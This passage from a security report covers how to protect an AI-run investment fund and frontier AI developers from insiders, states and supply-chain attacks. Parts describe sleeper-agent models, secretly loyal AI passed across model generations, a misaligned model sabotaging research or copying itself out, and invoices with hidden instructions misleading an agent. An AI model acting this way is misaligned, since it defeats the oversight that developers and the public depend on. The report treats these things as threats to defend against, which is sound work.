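These figures are too optimistic because the hosts may have something in common. Add a 1% chance of a flaw that opens all five at once, and the chance of losing the key with a threshold of three becomes

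0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116 ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1%. The shared flaw accounts for about nine-tenths of that. Going to seven hosts with a threshold of four would only reduce the total to 1.0%, while halving the chance of the shared flaw would reduce it to 0.6%.

Using different chips is one way to do this. Suppose two hosts use one type of processor, two use another and the fifth uses a third, and each type has its own 1% chance of a flaw that compromises every host using it. No single flaw can then compromise three hosts, and the chance of losing the key falls to about 0.44%, even though there are three possible flaws instead of one.

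Hosts can share other things besides chips. Castro and Liskov recommend that each host have its own administrator and root password, and its own version of the operating system and the service's code. For the fund, separate administrators matter most, because five hosts in five clouds are little better than one if the same engineer can log in to all of them or send them all an update. Putting hosts in different countries helps if the attacker is a government that can give orders to every provider on its territory.

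Signal, the encrypted messaging service, has put part of this into practice. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang et al., 2024) describes a system that splits each user's backup secret among Intel enclaves at Microsoft, AMD enclaves at Google and Amazon's Nitro enclaves, so an attacker has to break all three. The servers cost a quarter of a cent per user per year, and recovering a secret takes about a third of a second. Recovery stops if any one of the three is down, which Signal accepts because it puts secrecy first.

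Signal runs all three parts itself. Connell and colleagues considered dividing them among separate organisations but concluded that reliable, trustworthy ones are hard to find and expensive. All three parts also run Signal's software, so a single bug could affect them all.

A small fund would spend less on the servers than on running them. It would have to pay several administrators, maintain more than one version of its software and test each change on every version. Its invoices could also leak from more places, because ordinary replication gives every host a readable copy.

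### Why a language model is hard to replicate

Castro and Liskov's method requires every honest host to produce the same result from the same request. Hosts running the same language model may produce different results because of random sampling and rounding, which also make the model's replies hard to check by recomputation. For example, one honest host might propose paying an invoice today and another might propose waiting until Friday. The other hosts could not tell from the mismatch whether either was dishonest.

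The firm could fix the order of every operation, as Verde does, but this is harder across different makes of chip. The mix of chips that protects the key therefore makes it harder for the hosts to agree on the model's output.

A more practical arrangement is to run the model on one host and replicate everything else. The model proposes a payment, and the five hosts check it against the rules, the approvals and the spending total. These checks are ordinary software and give the same result on every host. Whoever controls the host that runs the model can still run it repeatedly and submit the proposal they prefer, but they cannot exceed the spending limit or sign alone.

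Running the same model on all five hosts would still leave the system dependent on one model's judgement, because an invoice with hidden instructions that misleads one copy would probably mislead the others. Different models would be less likely to make the same mistake, but they would disagree more often about legitimate payments, and a person would have to settle those cases.

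## Insiders and the division of authority

Insiders are the people who write the rules for the fund's agent, release new software and decide who may approve a payment. People have to do this work however many hosts the agent runs on.

An insider can steal the system, change what it obeys, or speak in its name. There are reported cases of all three involving AI, although the evidence is much better for some than for others.

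### Theft, altered instructions and impersonation

Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google with access to its designs for AI supercomputers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the documents to a personal computer.

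A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing.

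The defence argued that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If a disorganised thief could copy Google's files for about eleven months, a careful one could probably do at least as well.

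In the clearest case of changed instructions, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI altered the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions Grok receives before each conversation. After the change, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change and said someone had circumvented its review process for prompts. xAI did not name the employee. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

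The evidence for impersonation is weaker because it comes from social media posts rather than court findings or company admissions. Grigor and colleagues cite a 2024 post on X with evidence from a logging system that a developer had written messages in the name of an agent called raiba ai. They also cite allegations that other developers manipulated their agents' outputs to advertise crypto tokens or authorise salary payments. But impersonation requires only ordinary access, since whoever runs an agent's host can usually publish under its name.

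The damage also differs. xAI could restore the old prompt, but Google could not delete Ding's copies by changing a setting. Impersonation works only on people who cannot check where a message came from.

### Limiting what one person can do

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its owner's job requires. At the fund, a payments officer can approve invoices but cannot edit the rule file, and the developer who edits the rule file cannot install it. Temporary permissions should expire automatically, because people forget to remove them.

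This reduces theft, because people cannot copy files they cannot open, but it does not stop them from misusing files they need for their work. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) study how to protect the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress, which are close to what Ding took. Experts they consulted rated human spying and weaknesses in staffing and procedures as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level of skill. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing an organisation's information, staff and systems so that few people know the whole. This seriously hinders research, because researchers make progress by talking to one another, and the strictest levels restrict their travel and communication.

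Two-person approval makes an action depend on two people who can each refuse. The software holds a request until two authorised people have signed it with separate keys. The details decide whether this works:

- The signatures must cover a fingerprint of the exact change. If they cover only its title, the author can swap the contents afterwards.
- The author must not count as one of the two.
- Each approver needs a device that displays the change itself, because an administrator who controls the screen can show one change and submit another.
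- The machine that carries out the action must check both signatures. A web page that hides the "install" button until two people have clicked "approve" gives no protection against someone who can install the change directly.

Approvers read source code and rules, but the host runs a compiled program. A signed build links that program to the approved source. The firm compiles the source, computes the program's fingerprint and signs it with a release key, and the host refuses programs without a valid signature. As Grigor and colleagues point out, code signing shows who published a program but does not guarantee that later outputs came from it. Code signing would not have stopped the impersonations they describe.

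A signature also cannot show whether the program matches its source, so the firm still needs reproducible builds. To add hidden code, an insider then has to corrupt every builder or get the code past the reviewers.

A public release log prevents secret releases. The firm enters each release's fingerprint in an append-only log, and the host or key server accepts only releases that are in it. An insider can still release a malicious version, but it will leave a public record. Apple's Private Cloud Compute relies on such a log. If the firm keeps its source code private, outsiders will learn only that a release exists, so somebody with access to the code has to investigate any release that the firm did not announce.

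Newsday reports that after the Grok incident, xAI began publishing its system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change. This is useful, but it does not prove that Grok receives the published text, because an employee who can change the running prompt without review could leave the public copy unchanged. A release log is a stronger safeguard because the machine runs only what is in the log.

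### One rule change from request to release

Suppose the investment firm requires two approvals for payments above $50,000 and wants to raise that limit to $75,000. The limit is part of the measured code in the agent's enclave, and the outside auditor's key server releases the signing key only to versions of that code on an approved list.

| Step | What happens | Who could still decide alone |
|---|---|---|
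| Request | A payments manager asks for the higher limit and gives a reason | Nobody, because a request changes nothing |
| Edit | A developer changes the rule | Nobody, if the reviewers read the whole change |
| Review | Two other employees sign the exact text | The review system's administrator, who can waive the rule or invent a reviewer |
| Build | A server compiles the approved source | The build server's administrator, who can add code that no reviewer saw |
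| Signing | The firm signs the program's fingerprint | The holder of the release key, who can sign a different program |
| Logging | The firm publishes the fingerprint and waits two days | Nobody, but the wait is useless if nobody reads the log |
| Listing | The auditor adds the new version to the approved list | The key server's administrator, who can list any version |
| Start | The engineer restarts the agent | The engineer, who can keep running the old version while it is still listed |

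The rule is meant to restrain the payments staff, who cannot decide alone at any step. Nearly everyone who can is an administrator or holds a key. Adding a third reviewer would make a firm's procedure look stricter without removing any of these powers.

The firm can remove most of them by moving the checks to the key server. Before listing a version, the server could require the two reviewers' signatures, a matching build from the auditor, proof that the release has been in the log for two days, and a release signature made by two of the three key holders. A build containing the build administrator's hidden code would then fail to match the auditor's, and a single key holder could not sign a release alone. Removing the old version from the list prevents the engineer from choosing which limit applies.

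The key server's administrator is still a problem. The auditor could run the server in an enclave whose rules require both the firm and the auditor to sign every new entry, but updates to the server would need both signatures too. The two organisations could avoid this problem if the bank agrees to enforce the limit itself and to change it only when both ask.

A two-day wait is dangerous if the current rule is letting a thief take money. The firm can let any one officer lower the limit or stop the agent immediately, but require two people and the full wait to raise the limit or restart the agent. A dishonest officer could then halt payments, but that usually costs less than losing the fund.

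### The personnel programme in the SL5 draft

Technical controls determine how many people have to cooperate in an attack. Vetting and monitoring are meant to make that cooperation less likely. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a vetting and monitoring programme for AI developers. The preliminary draft of March 2026 also covers buildings, networks and chips. It aims at Security Level 5, the highest of RAND's five levels, which is meant to withstand the most capable states.

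The draft assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custody of model weights. All staff fill in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for background checks. The requirements then increase with the level.

| Control | Lower levels | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Baseline checks | Interviews with the person and verified references at SenL-4 and SenL-5 |
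| Repeat screening | Every 18 months at SenL-1 | Every 13 months at SenL-5 |
| Monitoring | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems at SenL-5 |
| Obligations | Confidentiality agreement at SenL-1 and SenL-2; reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs from SenL-3 | Notice of travel from SenL-4; restrictions after leaving the job at SenL-5 |

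The rules on foreign contacts and second jobs cover Ding's dealings with the two Chinese companies, but a thief can fail to report such ties. Ding's eleven months of copying could also have fallen between two screenings 13 months apart, so continuous monitoring would have been needed to catch it.

Two controls in the draft do not depend on judging anyone's character. One is dual authorisation, which requires two people for critical operations on protected models, including at least one SenL-5 custodian for work on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want software to enforce this, for example by splitting a secret so that neither person has all of it. An organisation that adopts the rule should choose a second person who does not report to the first.

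Two-person integrity applies the same idea to rooms to counter the interposer attacks. At least two authorised people must be present at all times in any area where staff store or process protected information. Only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort, so even SenL-4 employees and repair technicians need a SenL-5 escort, who must log what they do.

The draft also counts a misaligned AI model, one whose goals differ from its developer's, as a kind of insider, since it might sabotage research or copy itself out. The draft does not yet include controls specific to that threat.

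Thiergart and colleagues doubt the programme is enough. They call private vetting "inherently limited" and list as an open question whether Security Level 5 needs government involvement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think some measures at the highest levels may be impossible without government help. An AI company cannot simply request US security clearances for its staff. RAND explains that an applicant needs a government agency as sponsor and official duties that require classified information. Work involving a company's own trade secrets does not meet the second requirement.

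The US government may start helping AI companies vet their staff. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the ways for agencies to help willing companies, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. But government help could come with restrictions. The same article cites a report that officials had considered barring foreign employees of US labs from the most advanced models, until the industry objected.

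The doubt about vetting strengthens the case for dual authorisation, and Thiergart and colleagues give it as one reason for the measure. Dual authorisation is also the part of the programme that a small fund can afford.

### Leaders as insiders

Most insider programmes protect an organisation's leaders from its staff. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers the opposite danger, that a leader of an AI project or a government could use AI to seize power over a country. Forethought regards senior executives as the most serious insider threat in AI projects because they can demand permissions that nobody else would get.

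Even dictators need other people, who can refuse an order or report it. AI systems that replace those people could be loyal to one person. A chief executive with such a workforce could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, so that they appear to serve their users and the law while pursuing the executive's interests. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, some of which might eventually run government offices or military robots without any human except the executive knowing about it.

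Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their behaviour until a trigger appears. Forethought acknowledged in April 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that inserting a sleeper agent's behaviour unnoticed into a prominent model would be very difficult. But it worries that automating AI research removes the colleagues who would notice the tampering.

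Forethought proposes several checks:

- Different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI can do all the work.
- Several people review all the code used to build a model.
- Staff take a fingerprint of the weights straight after training, store it in several safe places and compare it regularly with the model in use.
- Auditors, ideally from outside, search for hidden goals with access to the model's internals, its training data, and the code and its history.
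- Models refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty, and the project logs and reviews how staff use them.

The fingerprint requires the fewest resources of these, but it proves only that nobody has changed the weights since training. If the model became disloyal during training, the fingerprint will still match. An enclave has the same limitation, since it would attest that the disloyal model is the approved one. At the fund, a model that secretly favoured one supplier could propose payments to that supplier, but could not exceed the daily limit or forge an approval.

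The most obvious objection is that the leader controls the checks, and Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of them. It replies that no one person can remove some checks, such as government oversight and contract terms, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. The first point depends on the checks being in place before the leader wants to remove them. The second is plausible but hard to test.

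It is also uncertain whether a secret loyalty could survive generations of testing. Forethought's argument that it could depends on auditors having weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to the model and its training data. The argument would be much weaker if outside auditors had comparable tools and full access, since Forethought does not claim that hiding a loyalty is inherently easier than finding it.

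The full scenario also requires that AI surpass top human experts and be widely used in governments and armies. The first condition is already a practical concern, since Thiergart and colleagues intend their standard mainly for a lab approaching fully automated AI research. Some of the remedies also conflict with ordinary security. Sharing a dangerous capability with more people makes it harder for one person to monopolise, but easier for a foreign state to steal. Forethought recognises this conflict and favours sharing such capabilities with a limited number of trusted outsiders.

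A firm has reason to include its leaders in the controls even if it doesn't believe in AI-enabled coups. If the fund's chief executive can replace both rule reviewers in an afternoon, the two-person rule binds everyone except the chief executive. Giving one of the two approvals to the outside auditor, whom the chief executive cannot dismiss without the board, would fix this.

### The administrator of approvals, collusion and coercion

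The administrator of an approval system may be able to create a second approver, reset a colleague's lost key and use the replacement, reduce the required number of approvals from two to one, or restore last year's list of approvers with a former employee on it. All later approvals would look valid. Changes to the list and replacements for lost keys therefore need the same two signatures as a rule change, and the signature checker needs an up-to-date copy of the list. With this requirement, nobody can restore access if both approvers lose their keys. It helps to keep a third key in a bank vault, which someone must guard.

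Two people who agree to rob the fund defeat a two-person rule, and a large pool of approvers makes such a pair more likely. Suppose each approver has an independent 2% chance of being willing to help. With only two approvers, the chance that both are willing is 0.04%. If any two of 20 managers can approve, the chance that the pool contains at least two willing ones is

1 − 0.98²⁰ − 20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 0.06,

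or 6%. They still have to find each other, which is risky, since a proposal to the wrong colleague may end in a report to the police.

The US standards agency NIST, whose controls Thiergart and colleagues build on, suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. If the system picks two of the 20 managers at random for each request, a particular pair comes up once in 190 requests on average. The system must then prevent a thief from withdrawing and resubmitting the same request until the colluding pair is picked. Choosing approvers from different organisations also helps, because they have different employers and fewer chances to become friends.

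Coercion is harder to design against, because the approvers may be honest. Someone who threatens an officer's family can obtain a valid signature, and the software cannot detect the coercion. The firm can give each officer a second code that seems to approve a request but silently raises an alarm. The two-day wait also gives a frightened officer time to warn somebody. Neither measure helps much if the officer believes the threat will continue after the alarm is raised, or if the pressure comes from a government that can legally forbid the officer to speak.

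## What a state can do that an administrator cannot

The fund's engineer has full control of one server but no influence over the companies that made its chips and software. A state may have that influence. It can also wait years for an opening, and its laws may force a cloud provider to cooperate and keep quiet about it.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

In the report that introduced its five security levels, RAND (2024) sorts attacks by the resources behind them into classes it calls operational capacities (OC). Each class includes the abilities of those below it.

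| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable person | Weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking tools |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, legitimate access |
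| OC4, standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

Thiergart and colleagues use the figures in the last row to define the main adversary in their SL5 draft. The budget covers one operation and excludes most of what the state has already spent. RAND gives the example of an unknown flaw in a web browser, which might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has one can use it again for much less.

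The classes describe individual operations, not the countries that run them. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the few that matter most to them. Nobody would spend $1 billion to rob a $10 million fund, but a state might spend that much to steal an AI developer's model weights.

States also share most of their methods with other attackers. RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights and found only eight that were probably infeasible for the three lower classes of attacker but feasible for a state. Its estimates are least certain for states, because its experts disagreed much more about the state classes, OC4 and OC5, than about weaker attackers. The public record is also skewed toward less advanced attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* lists 44 campaigns against American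 targets between 2012 and 2024 that the US government attributed to states, but many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Tampering with suppliers

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for monitoring networks. In 2020 hackers got into the system that compiled Orion and added hidden code. SolarWinds then signed the altered program with its own key and sent it out as a routine update. Up to 18,000 customers received it, and the hackers used it to break into nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, which denied it.

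Code signing did not stop the SolarWinds attack because the signature was genuine. The hidden code was not in SolarWinds' own source files, so a reproducible build of those files by an independent party would not have matched the released software, exposing the change.

A reproducible build would not have helped against the back door in XZ Utils, a free compression program found on most Linux systems, because anyone who compiled the official release would have got the same back door. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the program for more than two years, became a maintainer, and released two versions with the back door in early 2024. The back door would have let the holder of a particular private key run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it by chance while investigating why logins were taking half a second too long. By then it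 had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

Many security researchers suspect a state was behind the XZ Utils backdoor because of the patience involved, but nobody has publicly identified who used the name Jia Tan to plant it.

At the fund, a back door like this in the host's operating system would give a foreign agency the engineer's powers even if the engineer were honest. An enclave would still protect the signing key. But if the altered code were in a library the agent uses, it would be part of the measured program, and the auditor's key server would approve it.

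### Intercepting hardware in transit

An internal US National Security Agency (NSA) document from 2010 describes how agency staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to customers, installed surveillance devices and sent the equipment on. Edward Snowden leaked the document, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in 2014. Guards at a data centre cannot prevent such tampering, because it happens before the equipment arrives. It would also be practical to fit an interposer in a warehouse if the job takes only minutes.

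The evidence for other cases is weaker. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server boards made by Supermicro. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for a national AI security programme, would have the US government map the shipping routes and handling of AI hardware to find where someone could tamper with it.

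### Stealing a signing key

In May 2023 hackers began reading email on Microsoft's cloud service with login tokens they had forged using a Microsoft signing key from 2016 that should no longer have been in use. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it work for organisations' accounts too. The hackers read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

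The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, linked the group to China and called the intrusion preventable. China denied involvement. Microsoft has never established how the hackers got the key.

Stronger passwords would not have helped the victims, because the hackers did not log in. A verifier that relies on a signature has no defence against someone with the signing key. The State Department discovered the theft from logs of who had opened its mailboxes. At the time, Microsoft supplied those logs only to customers who paid extra.

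### Recruiting staff

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' list of methods includes bribery, extortion, seduction and placing an agent in a job. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former manager at Twitter, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors accused a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, of looking up more than 6,000 accounts for the Saudi government in 2015. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia before they could arrest him. Twitter's access controls did not stop this, because both men had access to user data through their jobs.

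A state also weakens the two-person rule. A dishonest manager normally risks exposure when looking for a partner, but an intelligence service can approach two managers separately, so neither needs to know about the other until both have agreed.

### Seizing or destroying the machine

In 2017 ExpressVPN, a company that hides its customers' internet traffic, said Turkish investigators had seized one of its servers during a murder inquiry. They found nothing useful, because the server kept no record of what customers did. The fund cannot copy this defence, because its agent has to keep a log. The fund can encrypt the log and store the key abroad, but a court may order the firm to hand over the key.

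Destroying a machine is easier than reading its data, and no enclave or proof prevents its destruction. Early in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia fired a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data centre, according to Microsoft, which was helping Ukraine defend its networks. Ukraine had changed its law a week before the invasion to let the government move its data to commercial clouds, and it quickly copied important systems to data centres elsewhere in Europe. Keeping copies in several countries protects liveness against an attack on any one country, but each copy also exposes the data to another government.

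### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Two days later the FBI said North Korea was responsible (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The FBI and the Secret Service named a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea rejects the accusation.

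AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) summarises Binance's first report on the theft. The title gives the loss in Singapore dollars.

| Date | What happened | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| June | A developer on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded a tool that hackers had altered | The download was the genuine tool |
| September | A second engineer downloaded malicious code after an online job interview | The employer was real |
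| 20 October | The hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet developers | Requests from an employee's computer come from the employee |
| 29 October | The hackers used one developer's computer and the other's credentials to start the withdrawals | Valid credentials belong to the person using them |

Binance noticed the June intrusion, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. But by then the hackers could have learned who worked on the wallets.

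The hackers emptied five wallets of 233 million units of one currency in four minutes, then kept taking other currencies for nearly four hours. Suspending withdrawals did not stop every transfer, because the hackers had changed permissions on the accounts and Binance had no ready procedure for revoking them. It froze about $2.85 billion. The fund should therefore rehearse its emergency stop, which must cancel permissions as well as block new payments.

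Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element of the hack was the victim's own AI tool. He said none of the other steps required a model. They were a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission.

Segal has an interest in the subject because Cybore sells a product that detects suspicious activity on video calls, but the argument fits the published facts. It shows that the hackers could have managed without AI of their own, not that they did. The published account doesn't explain what the internal tool did, so it is unclear how much the tool mattered. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had warned in July that internal AI tools with broad access could reveal information to people not allowed to see it. An agent with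 an employee's permissions keeps them when someone else uses that employee's computer.

Segal's advice is inexpensive to follow. Employees should run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine. Companies should promise not to punish anyone who reports a malicious download from a job interview, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job.

The theft took about five months and used familiar tricks, so a well-funded criminal group in RAND's third class could probably have done it. A state adds protection from arrest and the persistence to keep trying until one attempt succeeds. Binance says it blocked 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026.

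### When the law makes the operator obey

A legal order differs from all these attacks because the host operator carries it out, so nobody has to steal a password. The order may also forbid the operator from telling the customer. RAND warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker, and that companies will find it much harder to protect their models when a country's intelligence services use state power at home.

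Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection setting encrypts iCloud backups with keys only the user has. In January 2025, the British government secretly ordered Apple to make these backups accessible to it for users anywhere in the world, the Washington Post reported the next month. Apple did not have the keys, so the order in effect required it to change the product. Apple instead withdrew the setting in Britain and challenged the order before a tribunal.

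The British government does not confirm or deny such orders. It defends the power as necessary against terrorism and child abuse, and points out that investigators still need a warrant for each person's data. Apple says it has never built a back door and never will, because criminals would eventually find it too. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But in October the Financial Times reported a second order, issued in September and limited to British users.

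Because of Apple's encryption, the British government had to order a visible change instead of quietly getting a copy of users' data, but British users still lost the protection.

Article 7 of China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate" with intelligence work and to keep it secret. The US government has cited it as a reason to avoid equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Chinese officials reply that Article 8 protects the rights of people and organisations, and Huawei published a legal opinion that the law does not oblige it to install back doors. The law's wording partly supports these replies, but a company that received an improper order would have no independent court to turn to. It is not publicly known how often China's agencies use the law to issue such orders.

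American law reaches abroad as well. In June 2025 a lawyer for Microsoft's French subsidiary told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that data on French citizens would never go to US authorities without France's consent, though he said this had not happened so far. A fund that chooses a foreign cloud provider to escape its own government may become subject to another government.

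**The Pentagon and Anthropic.** Governments can also pressure a developer without giving it an order. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When negotiations failed, the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that this label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

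The department had used two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to consider it a security risk to keep building Claude into its systems. Anthropic had called the designation arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. After the ruling, it said it disagreed and was considering further review.

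A military that depends on a model has to consider whether the supplier could restrict its use, and a developer that sets limits has to consider whether a large customer could force it to remove them. Cryptography does not prevent that kind of pressure from working, because the developer is authorised to change its own rules. If the fund's government threatened the firm's licence unless it removed the $50,000 rule, the two reviewers might approve the change, and then the auditor's build would match and every signature would be valid. The public release log would at least show that something had changed.

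### The chipmaker as a point of pressure

A government may be able to obtain data held in an enclave, even though the cloud provider cannot read that data and so cannot hand it over. The government could order the provider to fit an interposer, or it could go to the company that made the chip.

The fund's key server accepts an attestation report if the manufacturer's certificates cover the key that signed it and the measurement matches the expected one. Neither check proves that a chip exists, because anyone with the manufacturer's private certificate key can create an attestation key, certify it, and sign a report with any measurement. A list of approved processors can stop a thief who extracts one chip's key, but not someone with the certificate key, who could put an approved processor's number in the false certificate.

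A state could instead obtain firmware that copies protected memory and carries the manufacturer's genuine signature. Some attestation reports identify low-level firmware only by a version number, which the manufacturer assigns, so the malicious firmware could have the same number as the real one. The state would still have to install the firmware on the fund's server, but it could order the cloud provider to do that.

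No public evidence shows that a state has done either of these things to Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. That part is conjecture, but there are precedents for each step:

- **Secret ownership.** The CIA and West German intelligence bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. For decades it sold machines that they could break to governments around the world, as the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020.
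- **Compelled signing.** In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI said it wanted access to one phone. Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger every iPhone and that the court lacked the authority. The FBI withdrew after another company unlocked the phone, so no higher court decided the question.
- **Stolen keys.** In 2022 a criminal group stole two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates, and other hackers used them to sign malware. These were old certificates for Windows software, not keys for its chips.

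Governments already treat chipmakers as companies that other states might use against them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, after US lawmakers had proposed requiring location tracking in exported chips. NVIDIA said its chips had no back doors or remote off switches, and the regulator published no evidence of either.

A chipmaker also has strong reasons to resist adding a back door, since the discovery of even one could drive away foreign customers for years. A state that had a back door would probably save it for the most valuable targets, so the risk is small for the fund and more serious for a developer of frontier models.

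Using chips from several makers protects against a shared design flaw, but Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so one government could approach all three. The fund could instead split its signing key among four hosts, two with American processors and two with Chinese ones, and require three signatures. Neither government could then sign a payment through its own chipmakers, though either could block every payment by disabling two hosts.

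## Facilities designed to withstand a state

A developer that runs its models in another company's data centre depends on that company's guards and on how it responds to legal orders. The developer can instead build its own site and control every cable, machine and person that enters. This could make sense for the company that makes the agent's model, though not for the investment firm.

### RAND's five security levels

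RAND's 2024 report defines a security level for each of its five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, a log of who opened them |
| SL2 | Professionals who take easy opportunities | Weights only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
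| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading states in their standard operations | A hardware limit on outgoing data, enclaves, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, mathematical proofs for key hardware, eight independent layers |

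A layer is independent if it should still protect the weights after every other layer has failed. The higher levels need more layers because a state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

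### The isolated network in the SL5 draft

In their SL5 draft of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues turn the highest security level into a design for an AI developer's network, buildings and chips. This first version covers only the measures that take years to prepare.

The developer's network is not connected to the internet or any other outside network. It can link several sites, including offices, so researchers do not all have to work next to the servers. The network contains smaller enclosures for the machines that hold protected models' weights. Thiergart and colleagues call these "Weight Enclaves", but each is a group of machines in one building, not a region of a processor.

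Staff train, run and study the protected models inside the enclosures, where all code must pass tests and be signed before it runs. In the wider network, researchers can try out unreviewed code on confined machines, and AI models can run experiments they have written themselves, so small experiments don't have to wait for a review.

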